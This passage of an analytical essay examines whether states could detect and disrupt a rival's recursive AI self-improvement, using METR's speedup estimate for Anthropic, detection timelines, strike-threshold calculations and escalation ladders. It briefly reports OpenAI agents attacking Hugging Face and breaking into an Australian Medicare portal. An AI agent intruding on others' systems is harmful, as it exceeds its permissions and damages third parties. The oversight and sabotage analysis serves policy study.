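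The estimated acceleration depends a good deal on the choice of data and method. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4 times. METR suggests that the earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

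Anthropic's own recent estimates were somewhat lower. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card, or technical report, published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speedup at 1.5 or more. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR said its own figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would account for a speedup of about 1.8x. Under the simple version of Amdahl's law, the work that Claude leads can't explain a speedup that large, because even making that work instantaneous would give an overall speedup of only 1.35x. Most of the gain would have to come from work that people and AI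 do together, or from AI helping researchers choose better experiments.

The dates also support this, since the faster period starts in October 2025 and Claude still led less than 1% of the work in February 2026. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that research still advances mainly through AI assistance, but that there are signs fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

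In informal Slack polls, employees estimated their own speedup to be much higher, at up to 12 times. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and an individual's speedup isn't the same as the company's. Someone who finishes her own tasks twelve times faster still has to wait for reviewers and chips. In May, METR had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, among other things.

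The index behind the twofold figure covers tasks that are easy to check, where the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study would look strongest, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, either. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said revealing what drives the speedup would harm Anthropic commercially and help other developers go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

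In the earlier toy model, a project that ran at three times the ordinary pace would end up only 18 months ahead of its rival, which is not a decisive lead. By that standard, the pace METR measured is too slow to justify an attack, even at the top of its range. But METR measured assisted research at one company, and a recursion could go much faster.

A doubled pace also doesn't establish whether the feedback can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration suggested it couldn't yet. If Anthropic gained most of its speed by adopting agents widely for the first time, progress might settle at the new pace. But if each better model makes the next arrive sooner, progress will keep accelerating. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it had changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident in this conclusion.

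### Share and speed as separate red lines

A rival could base a red line on how much of the research AI systems do or on how fast capabilities improve. The evidence from Anthropic supports different conclusions depending on which measure the rival chooses.

| Possible red line | Evidence from Anthropic | Crossed by late 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI does all the research without people | No measured work at AL5 | No |
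| AI leads a quarter of the research | 26% in August | Yes, by Anthropic's own ratings |
| Progress is twice as fast as before | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 | Too close to call |

The share of work that Claude leads rose more than 26-fold in six months, while progress roughly doubled against a baseline that ended in October 2025. A rival would have been far too alarmed if it had used the share to measure speed, and would have missed the acceleration if it had watched only for full autonomy. In May, METR similarly criticized Anthropic's risk assessment for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

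Thresholds based on speed are hard to apply even with inside access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, as saying after she read the November assessment that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

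A company can also change the share of research that AI does autonomously without changing its technology. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could do autonomously from research that it actually does, since regulation or slow adoption may keep people in their jobs. A company whose models no longer needed supervision could stay at AL4 by having people approve each task. It could later remove those people in a day, and no new model or data centre would signal the change.

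A limit on one especially capable model might only shift the work to other models. In August, after OpenAI tightened security on its Astra model, Astra-class models' use of computing power in the training work OpenAI tracked fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. OpenAI concludes that companies will naturally find other uses for computing power that new controls free up.

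The speed of AI progress is closer to what a rival fears than the share of research work that is automated, but speed takes time to measure. METR's estimate compares about a year of recent progress with the period before it. In the toy model, a recursion at ten times the ordinary pace produces a decisive lead in two months, so a rival that waited for a reliable trend would act too late. The share of automated work can rise earlier, but it is a poor guide to how fast progress will be.

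A deterring state might therefore respond to a rising share of AI work by asking for inspections, and save its more serious threats for evidence of speed. Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report both, along with how they divide their research spending and whether AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. That share would be a better guide to speed than the share of work, because an agent can do all the engineering on a project and still contribute nothing to the next model.

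## How long rivals would need to detect, decide and disrupt

An AI company can count how much of its research AI systems do, and its own government can make it report the result. A foreign rival has to find out in some other way, then judge what the evidence means, decide how to respond and carry out the response. The toy model assumed that all of this would take three months. There is much better evidence for how long some of these steps take than for others.

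### What shows from outside

Arnold argues that MAIM relies too much on computing power, chips and data centres, which outsiders can observe. Progress may depend just as much on new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data, which cannot be photographed. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and built with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models needed. Arnold quotes a report that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, which suggested that American intelligence had not warned them.

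Officials' surprise is weak evidence of what the agencies knew. But the surprise became public only because DeepSeek released the model, and a company running a secret recursion wouldn't have to release anything.

Large data centres are much easier to watch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, at about 130 megawatts. It cites an estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, which is few enough for an intelligence agency to track. Hiding a new one would be hard but perhaps not impossible, since a state could power it with reactors like those on some aircraft carriers, which produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

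Chips are harder to follow than buildings. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), outsiders can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them, and can probably trace all but about a million of the rest. Hiding a facility with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but nobody can rule it out. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about as much computing power as the American company xAI had at the time.

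Inspectors could find more chips than spies could. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the United States and China could together track down 98.5% of existing chips. They would need auditors and the chipmakers' customer records, and a state spying alone may not be able to get either.

### A recursion in a known building

Rivals might not detect an AI recursively improving only its software, even if they knew where every chip in the world was. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips. It considers AI research harder to detect than the secret weapons programmes intelligence agencies have looked for in the past.

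Suppose a company uses half of its chips to serve customers and the other half for research. It could start a recursion by letting AI systems take over the research half, then moving some of the customer chips to research as well. This would require no new buildings or chips, so a satellite would record the same data centre giving off about as much heat as the week before.

Some outward signs might remain, such as the company rationing its products, delaying its next release or no longer hiring researchers. But each of these has an ordinary explanation, and a rival that reacted to all of them would raise many false alarms. Arnold describes how even a highly visible sign could cause one. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a powerful new architecture.

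### What a spy could learn

The best evidence is inside the company, and a capable state may already have access to it. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax", and intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals. Delaney also doubts that American companies could stop China from following their technical work. Such access answers much of Arnold's objection, because someone who reads a company's internal messages can learn about its algorithms as easily as about its chips.

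Arnold agrees that security is lax but thinks this mostly helps China. The United States would have to infiltrate Chinese companies that have close ties to their government, in a country with few legal limits on counterintelligence. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, which helps American analysts somewhat, but a released model is poor evidence of what its developer is doing now.

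Rivals' access to the project could also get worse during a recursion. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that a project might set so many AI systems to finding and fixing bugs that even a major state would struggle to break in. Spies can also read human researchers' discussions or recruit one of the researchers, but the staff would know less if AI systems did the research. Only a few people might understand what was going on, and the records might be far too long for anyone to read.

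*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but also produce a lot of noise and disinformation, and concludes that human sources will become more important. This is a problem for a state monitoring a rival's automated AI research, because automation has by definition replaced most of the people worth recruiting as sources.

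Detection also involves luck. *Agreements Have a Clock* treats the discovery of a secret breakout as a random event with the same chance of happening each month. If a rival takes three months on average to detect a breakout, it has only a 28% chance of detecting one within the first month. To have a 90% chance, its average detection time would have to be about 13 days.

Much weaker monitoring can still deter a breakout if a state would lose more from being discovered than it would gain from succeeding. In the paper's main example, a 32% chance of discovery within a 12-month window is enough, though a state that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of going undetected in that window.

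Detection might therefore take from about a week, for a state that already reads the company's messages, to six months or more, for one that has to rely on satellites and rumours, though both figures are guesses.

### Two incidents from 2026

After noticing something, a state has to work out what it means. Two incidents in 2026 show how long OpenAI took to work out what its own agents had done. In July, agents that the company was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In June, another OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

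*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) dates the first recorded action against Hugging Face to 9 July and the entry into its main systems to 11 July. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and that OpenAI contacted it that day but didn't realize until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. The Australian dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the Australian government released.

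| Interval | Dates in 2026 | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the end of the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI connects it to its own agents | 13 July to 20 July | 7 |
| From the Australian intrusion until OpenAI's security team has a record of it | 18 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 55 |
| From that record until OpenAI emails the Australian agency | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
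| From the email until the Prime Minister's office hears | 10 September to 19 September | 9 |

(The intrusion took place early on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in Universal Time.)

The Australian government didn't discover the intrusion on its own. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to investigate why government systems had missed it. News of the break-in took three months to reach the Prime Minister's office.

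A foreign state watching a secret project would have much less information than OpenAI did. OpenAI had the logs and could question its own staff, and in July it also had a victim that had noticed the attack and was willing to exchange information. A recursion might harm nobody outside the company until it was too late, in which case no victim would raise the alarm.

OpenAI, however, wasn't urgently looking for the Australian intrusion. Its staff found it while reviewing billions of past runs, and the company reported it to a mailbox meant for tips from the public, where it sat for a day and a half before anyone dealt with it. An agency that feared a rival's recursion would be searching for one and would presumably have a faster way to reach its head of government. The 29-day gap also had more to do with how long OpenAI took to tell anyone than with how hard the evidence was to understand.

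OpenAI also had a simpler question to answer than a rival would. It had to establish what an agent had done, and it could do that from the logs. A rival would have to judge how much of a project's research was running without people and how fast the research was going. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR needed eleven weeks to reach a rough estimate of speed. A spy agency with a few stolen messages might need longer, or might settle for a cruder answer.

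### Deciding to attack

The incidents provide no evidence of how long rivals would take to decide whether to attack another country, because nobody involved had to make that decision. Neither Delaney nor Hendrycks and Khoja estimate this time, so any figure for it is an assumption.

Delaney gives a reason to expect governments to approve cyberattacks sooner than missile strikes. States already carry out cyberattacks on one another, so a government could probably approve one through its usual procedures. Missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI facilities are far outside current norms, and Delaney thinks they would require China to radically rethink its foreign and military policy, a change that "may not occur in time".

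Delaney, Hendrycks and Khoja note that strategic thinking can change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. But a change that takes years helps only if it is complete before recursive self-improvement starts. Delaney suggests that those who want deterrence to work prepare war plans for several scenarios, so that leaders who suddenly decide to stop a rival's project don't have to improvise an attack.

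The escalation ladder adds to the delay. If covert sabotage fails, analysts would need time to find that out, since the failure might not be obvious from abroad. The government would then have to decide whether to try something more violent, which is likely to be a harder decision than the first.

*Agreements Have a Clock* models an agreement between rivals in which a state that catches the other cheating responds by restarting its own AI development, which should be easier to approve than an attack. If it can restart without delay, the agreement can last until month 18.9. A one-month delay reduces that to month 14.8, and a two-month delay to month 10.9. Each month of delay therefore shortens the longest possible agreement by about four months, though these dates depend on invented payoffs.

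### How long sabotage lasts

The attack itself could be quick if the attacker's cyber command has prepared for it, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that an American project built with parts from existing suppliers could have Chinese "trojan horses" hidden in its data centres, and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. A state that already had such access might be able to act within days of an order, while a state without it could need months to prepare.

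Even a successful attack may not delay developers much, because they can return to the last good version of a model. Abecassis, writing for MIRI, adds that developers track performance closely during training and would probably notice interference before training finished. Attacks that damage hardware also have limits. Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, likely affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips are spread across sites with different equipment and different operators, who could turn off the power to stop an attack from spreading.

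If an attack destroyed 11% of the chips in a project running at ten times the ordinary pace, and the pace fell in proportion, the project would still run at 8.9 times the ordinary pace. It would make a year's worth of ordinary progress in 41 days instead of 36 or 37.

Erasing work doesn't help much either. The total delay from an attack is:

delay = time the project is stopped + (progress erased / speed of the project)

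Suppose an attack erases a year of ordinary progress. After restarting, a project running at twice the ordinary pace would need six months to make up the loss, and one running at ten times that pace would need about five weeks. The real loss would probably be smaller, since the project would have saved copies of most of its work and its staff might remember which ideas had worked.

A project can't, however, make up time spent at a standstill by doing the same work faster. Three months without power would delay it by three months at any speed, and at ten times the ordinary pace it would have made 30 months of ordinary progress in that time.

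The attack has to stop the leader's project for long enough to keep its lead below the decisive 24 months until the rival starts its own recursion, which happens after six months in the toy model. If the leader runs at five times the ordinary pace and the attack lands after three months, when the lead is 18 months, a stop of a little over five weeks is enough. If the leader runs at ten times the ordinary pace and an early warning lets the attack land after one month, the stop has to last more than three and a half months. In the faster case, the rival has less time to prepare and has to stop the project for longer.

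Sabotage that lasts this long is hard to do quietly. Blocking the supply of new chips would not be enough, because recursive self-improvement could continue on the chips already installed. Delaney notes that developers might move to hardened underground data centres or spread the work over many sites, though this would be slow and costly to arrange. He also describes a high-altitude nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse could set AI development back by years, but few governments would consider that sabotage.

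### Three estimates of response time

The table adds up the times for the four steps. It counts disruption as complete when the project stops, and doesn't cover how soon the project restarts.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | 1 week | 8 weeks | 26 weeks | The middle figure borrows the 55 days before OpenAI had a record of the Australian intrusion; the others are assumptions |
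| Judge | 1 week | 4 weeks | 11 weeks | The low figure borrows OpenAI's seven days in July and the high one METR's eleven weeks; the middle is an assumption |
| Decide | 1 week | 4 weeks | 13 weeks | Assumptions |
| Disrupt | 1 week | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | Assumptions |
| Total | 4 weeks | 18 weeks | 58 weeks | |

Nine of the twelve entries are assumptions, and the other three come from cases that differ a lot from spying on a foreign recursion. The totals are useful mainly for identifying which assumptions matter.

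In the toy model, a recursion must run at more than four times the ordinary pace to produce a decisive lead. A rival that responds in four weeks can stop a recursion running at up to about 20 times the ordinary pace, which covers most of the speeds that Forethought considers likely. If the response takes 18 weeks, the middle estimate, that limit falls to a little over five times, so deterrence works only for speeds between four and just over five times the ordinary pace. If it takes 58 weeks, deterrence fails at every speed, because a recursion that could become decisive would have done so long before, and the rival would have started its own after six months anyway.

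The steps can overlap. If a government debates its options while analysts are still studying the evidence, the middle total could drop from 18 weeks to 14, which raises the upper limit to about six and a half times the ordinary pace. If a first attack fails, another four weeks to decide and two to disrupt would bring the total to 24 weeks and lower the limit to barely above four times the ordinary pace.

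Detection makes the largest difference, taking up almost half of both the middle and the high totals. The two countries probably also differ most on this step. If a source inside the project cuts detection from eight weeks to one and the other steps stay the same, the middle total falls to 11 weeks, and the rival can stop a recursion running at up to eight times the ordinary pace. On Arnold's account of who can spy on whom, China is more likely than the United States to have such a source.

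## How short warning pushes states to act on ambiguous evidence

If a response takes 18 weeks, the middle estimate, a state may have to start one before its analysts know whether a recursion has begun. RAND, an American research organisation, ran exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Participants who expected the first country with AGI to gain a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant cutting short the government's usual procedures.

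### Striking now or waiting for another look

A simple calculation shows how weak the evidence could be when a state decides to strike. Let p be the probability that a rival has begun a recursion. Striking does the state harm C, which includes the risk of war, whether or not the recursion is real. If a real recursion succeeds, the state loses L. The state will soon get another look at the evidence, and s is the probability that it could still stop a real recursion then. (In the toy model, s stood for speed.) Assume for now that strikes always work and that the next look shows for certain whether the recursion is real.

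Striking now costs C. Waiting costs nothing if there is no recursion. If there is one, the state pays C for a later strike with probability s, and loses L with probability 1 − s. Striking now is the cheaper choice when:

p > C / (sC + (1 − s)L)

Suppose the loss is 20 times the cost of a strike.

| Chance of still being in time at the next look (s) | Strike now if p is above |
| --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 51% |
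| 0.5 | 9.5% |
| 0 | 5% |

A state that will almost certainly get a second chance to strike can wait until a recursion is more likely than not, but a state with no second chance should strike even if the probability is only one in twenty. If L, the harm a strike would prevent, is no larger than C, the harm it would cause, no value of p justifies a strike. Wildeford and Delaney write that China might put L well above C because it could prefer the risk of war to American domination.

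Most strikes at these low thresholds would hit a project that wasn't running a recursion. Suppose a recursion is under way on 2% of the occasions when an intelligence agency looks. The agency detects 90% of real recursions, but it also raises an alarm 10% of the time when there is none. After an alarm, p is about 16%. The state waits if s is 0.95 but strikes if s is 0.5, and about five in six of those strikes are mistaken, even if the state isn't reckless and reads its evidence correctly.

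### How beliefs about speed change the threshold

A state will have a low s if it expects a fast recursion, because its next look at the evidence may come too late, and a lower L if it expects a slow one, because the leader may never get far ahead. The figures below are invented.

| What the state expects | s | L | Strike now if p is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A recursion lasting weeks | 0.1 | 20C | 5.5% |
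| A recursion lasting months | 0.8 | 20C | 21% |
| A recursion lasting years, with a small lead | 0.95 | 2C | 95% |

In the middle row, takeoff happens at the speed at which deterrence is supposed to work, but the state still strikes when it is nearly 80% sure that nothing is happening.

Even a small chance of a fast recursion can lower the threshold a long way. Forethought's model puts the chance that a recursion would make ten years of progress within four months at about 10%. Suppose a state treats that outcome as too late to stop, treats any slower recursion as stoppable, and expects its next good evidence in four months. Then s is 0.9 and the threshold is 34%, or 50% if the slower recursions would do no harm. Without the 10% chance of a fast recursion, the state would have no reason to strike before it was certain. Arnold expects both the United States and China to recognize that a fast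 takeoff is possible and that they might not detect it.

All the quantities in the formula are beliefs. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that the actual rate of progress matters less for deterrence than what leaders believe about it. A government that wrongly expects a recursion to take three weeks will strike as early as one that expects this correctly. Mueller also allows that China's leaders might have no interest in a strike because they might prefer to let the Americans get to AGI first, steal the results and put them to better use.

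In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states can easily misjudge each other. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. For a state deciding whether to strike or wait, transparency makes the next round of evidence more informative, but speed makes it more likely to come too late. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is dangerous in itself because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

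Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither American nor Chinese officials seem to expect a sudden, decisive change. He thinks superintelligence will emerge unevenly, through many small steps, and that leaders will be able to see this. If so, no single step would carry a large L. But public warnings could change what officials expect. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, quotes the paper in which Chan and colleagues warn that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close". They also say that an explosion is far from certain, and they want governments to prepare for one. A government that believed the warning while watching a rival would have a lower s.

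### Relaxing the assumptions

Strikes may fail, which raises the threshold. If a strike works with probability k, whether now or later, the threshold becomes C / (sC + k(1 − s)L). With s at 0.5 and L at 20C, it rises from 9.5% to 18% if strikes work half the time, and to 67% if they work one time in ten. A state that doubts sabotage will work therefore has more reason to wait. James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the collection, argues that a state that suspects a rival has penetrated its computer systems can't be confident that any complex operation will work as planned. He thinks this could mildly favor peace if it affects both sides equally.

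A strike may also just delay the project, as MIRI expects. If the state needs five strikes to get the protection that one was supposed to provide, the cost is 5C, and the threshold at s = 0.5 rises from 9.5% to 40%.

The assumption that the next look settles the matter is more worrying, because relaxing it makes strikes more likely. The patient state, with s at 0.95, had a threshold of 51%. If there is an even chance that the next look reveals nothing new, the threshold falls to 34%. If the state expects to learn nothing, the threshold falls to 5%, however slow the recursion is. That state would face the same decision next month with the same evidence and slightly less time, so a slow recursion only helps a state that can use the extra time to find out more.

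The size of L is uncertain too. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that America's rivals might doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, or that the United States would use one to threaten their survival. If a state thinks there is an even chance that AI can provide such an advantage, and an even chance that the United States would use it this way, a feared loss of 20C becomes an expected loss of 5C. With s at 0.5, the threshold rises from 9.5% to 33%. Even partial reassurance could make a large difference. If the United States persuaded the state that it was half as likely to use its advantage this way, the threshold would rise to 57%.

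Such a promise is hard to make believable, though. One difficulty, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that the promise has to bind a country that may soon be much more powerful than everyone who could punish it for breaking its word. Another, which they call the type shift problem, is that leaders change, and overwhelming power may change what they want. Delaney suggests that the United States could write a rule into its AI systems against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and have them block attempts to build a new AI without the rule, but he doubts that it would want to constrain itself so tightly. Even a believable promise not to use superintelligence against rivals would not reassure a state that fears the developer will lose control of it.

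Governments also may not decide by comparing expected losses. Abecassis, writing for MIRI, thinks deep uncertainty could make them cautious about taking risks with something they don't understand, or lead them to assume the worst about a rival and act first.

### False alarms and fear of attack

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a malfunction, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

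Petrov had several advantages that a government watching for a recursion would lack. He knew roughly what a real attack would look like, and he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Nobody has seen a recursion, so a government wouldn't know how to recognize a false report of one. Ground radar could also check the satellite warning within minutes. If Petrov had been wrong, the Soviet Union could still have retaliated, but a state that relies on preemption can't count on being able to do so.

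Errors accumulate when a state has too little time to check its evidence. An agency that assesses the evidence once a month, with a 10% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 72% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If it waits for a second source that is equally fallible but independent, the chance that both are wrong in any month is 1%, and the chance of a confirmed false alarm over the year falls to 11%. A state that believes it has no time for a second source has to accept the 72% risk.

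Fear of the other side's fear can make this worse. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

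Arnold describes a similar spiral between AI powers. A state that believes it is close to superintelligence expects its rival to attack, so it considers attacking first. The rival knows this, which gives it another reason to hurry.

The effect on the threshold can be large. Suppose the patient state, whose threshold is 51%, would lose 5C if attacked first and could prevent the attack by striking now. If it sees a 5% chance of an attack before its next look, its threshold falls to 38%, and at 10% it falls to 26%. At 20%, the state strikes whether or not it thinks there is a recursion. As each side becomes readier to strike, the other also has to consider a higher chance of attack.

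Arnold's spiral depends on a first strike protecting the attacker. Destroying a rival's data centres wouldn't stop its missiles, so a leader that feared a missile strike would gain little by attacking first. The spiral is more plausible in cyberspace, where each side might hope to disable the other's hackers or cut off the access they have already gained. But the leader would probably be more tempted to move first by finishing the recursion sooner.

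### How the threatened state reacts

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, who wrote an early critique of MAIM at RAND, doubt that a threatened state would back down. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that halting development would have about the same consequence for a state as a maiming attack, "loss of the program". If sabotage succeeds nine times in ten and the target loses only its project, a state that carries on has a one in ten chance of keeping the project, compared with none if it stops. The threat has to put something else at risk to change this calculation.

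Delaney gives several reasons why the United States might stop anyway. The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. The government could present a halt as its own decision, made for safety. China might also slow its own development in return, since a government frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on itself. But China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so the United States might think it was bluffing. American hawks might also see backing down as weakness.

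In the other part of the RAND critique, on premature attacks, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too poor to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for acting. In a passage Mazarr quotes from their essay, they warn that each side would watch the other so intently, and misread it so easily, that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

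A state that expects an attack has good reason to react in ways that make its rival more nervous. For example, it might hurry, since Mazarr points out that a state whose project reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes may be able to prevent the strike. A government that expects an attack in six months therefore has a strong incentive to finish in five. Hurrying lowers s for the state watching it and probably leaves less time for safety checks.

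The threatened state might hide its progress instead. Arnold suggests that China could rationally try to avoid sabotage by spreading false information that made it seem further behind than it was, perhaps in a campaign designed by AI. But once the United States suspected this, it would no longer be reassured by an absence of evidence. Its next look at the evidence would be less likely to resolve the uncertainty, the same change that lowered the patient state's threshold from 51% towards 5%.

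Hardening a project against attack can be just as provocative while the hardening is under way. Suppose a strike now would succeed nine times in ten, but a strike in a few months, after the project has moved underground, would succeed only half the time. If the chance of success stayed at nine in ten, the patient state would strike at 54% confidence. Because that chance is falling, it strikes at 11%, even though the recursion is no faster.

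Researchers disagree about whether to harden AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney says people who want MAIM to work should keep projects below the highest level of security, so that rivals can watch them and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. Mazarr, by contrast, wants states to hide, disperse and defend their AI infrastructure until nobody thinks a strike worthwhile. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour a more resilient AI industry.

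If L is 20 times C, a strike is no longer worthwhile once its chance of success falls to 5%, so Mazarr's approach could be stable if a state achieved it. The danger is in the months or years of construction before then. Mazarr compares the result to nuclear peace, which rested on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike. Missile submarines protect that ability, but a hardened AI project also protects an attempt to gain a decisive advantage.

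The effect of hardening therefore depends on what a state hardens. Frelinger and Mueller also want the United States to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, and Mazarr wants better protection for critical infrastructure. These measures reduce what the state would lose if a rival got ahead, so they can raise its threshold for striking without making the rival's AI project look more threatening.

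### Whether there is time for a graduated response

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could cause premature attacks, but they reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if no one had proposed MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright preventive war if it lost hope of stealing its rivals' models or disrupting their work. They argue that MAIM would replace this unstructured preemption with talks about red lines, verification and an escalation ladder. They add that a rival that continued its work despite the first small attacks would reveal its intentions.

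The first part of the reply is convincing, since a state with no declared policy of sabotage would still have to weigh p, C, L and s. But adopting MAIM could change these quantities. A state that announces it will sabotage recursions gives its rivals a reason to hide them. A state that prepares attacks in advance can respond faster, which increases s, but may also find it easier to act on a false alarm. Arnold raises the possibility that sabotage plans would activate automatically, which would remove the chance for someone like Petrov to intervene.

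Whether graduated responses would help depends on how many fit into the window. The table uses the toy model and the ladder's four rungs, from covert sabotage to broader hostilities. The quick state lands its first attack after four weeks and takes two more weeks for each further rung. The typical state lands its first attack after 18 weeks and takes six more for each further rung, as in the middle estimates. The table assumes that failed attacks cause no delay.

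| Speed of recursion | Lead becomes decisive | Rungs the quick state can try | Rungs the typical state can try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 times ordinary | After about 19 weeks | All four | One |
| 10 times ordinary | After about 9 weeks | Three | None |
| 20 times ordinary | After about 4 weeks | One | None |

The typical state never gets to escalate step by step. In the one case where it can act in time, it can take only one action, and it may well choose a violent one because it won't get to try anything else. Even the quick state has only two weeks between attacks, which leaves the other government little time to back down.

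Partly successful sabotage would improve these numbers. If covert sabotage halted a project for six weeks, the typical state would have time for another rung. A state might therefore start with the mild attack most likely to cause a long delay, even if another mild attack would send a clearer signal.

States are also tempted to launch mild attacks on weaker evidence. Suppose a cyberattack has a tenth of the downside of a missile strike for the attacker and works three times in ten. With s at 0.5, the state should launch it when p is above about 3%, compared with 9.5% for a missile strike that always works. A ladder would probably produce more mistaken attacks, each doing less harm. This is a good trade if the victims respond mildly, but a much worse one if a few mistaken cyberattacks persuade a government that its rival is trying to cripple it, because each attack then has a far greater downside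 than the attacker thought.

### Buying more time

States could also try to make early strikes less attractive by giving each other more warning. Chan and colleagues propose measures that might do this, including a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities, auditors embedded in AI companies and international sharing of information about incidents. They also want governments to clarify how deterrence would apply to an intelligence explosion, so that nobody escalates unexpectedly.

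If everyone obeyed a speed limit, it would keep the leader's advantage small, which lowers L, and give rivals longer to look at the evidence, which raises s. But the limit would be hard to enforce, because METR's rough estimate of Anthropic's speed took eleven weeks, and a project secretly running at ten times the ordinary pace could gain a decisive lead sooner than that. The limit would therefore need faster checks than METR's, perhaps on how much computing power AI systems may use for research without human review.

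Embedded auditors could provide those checks. Suppose a real recursion is equally likely to pass the point of no return on any day, and takes 90 days on average to do so. If L is 20C and each check is conclusive, the time between checks has a large effect.

| Time until the next look | Chance of still being in time | Strike now if p is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days | 37% | 8% |
| 30 days | 72% | 16% |
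| 7 days | 93% | 41% |

Weekly checks instead of checks every 90 days raise the threshold from 8% to 41% without slowing the recursion. Of the measures Chan and colleagues propose, they would probably do the most to discourage a hasty strike, provided the rival sees the results and believes them.

Chan and colleagues recommend auditors mainly to help governments supervise companies in their own countries. A Chinese official would have little reason to trust an American auditor's assurance that nothing was happening, or vice versa. Foreign inspectors would be more convincing, but Arnold warns that the access needed to monitor a project could also help a rival steal from it. Inspectors might reduce this risk by answering only a narrow question, such as whether people still review the changes that AI systems make to a new model.

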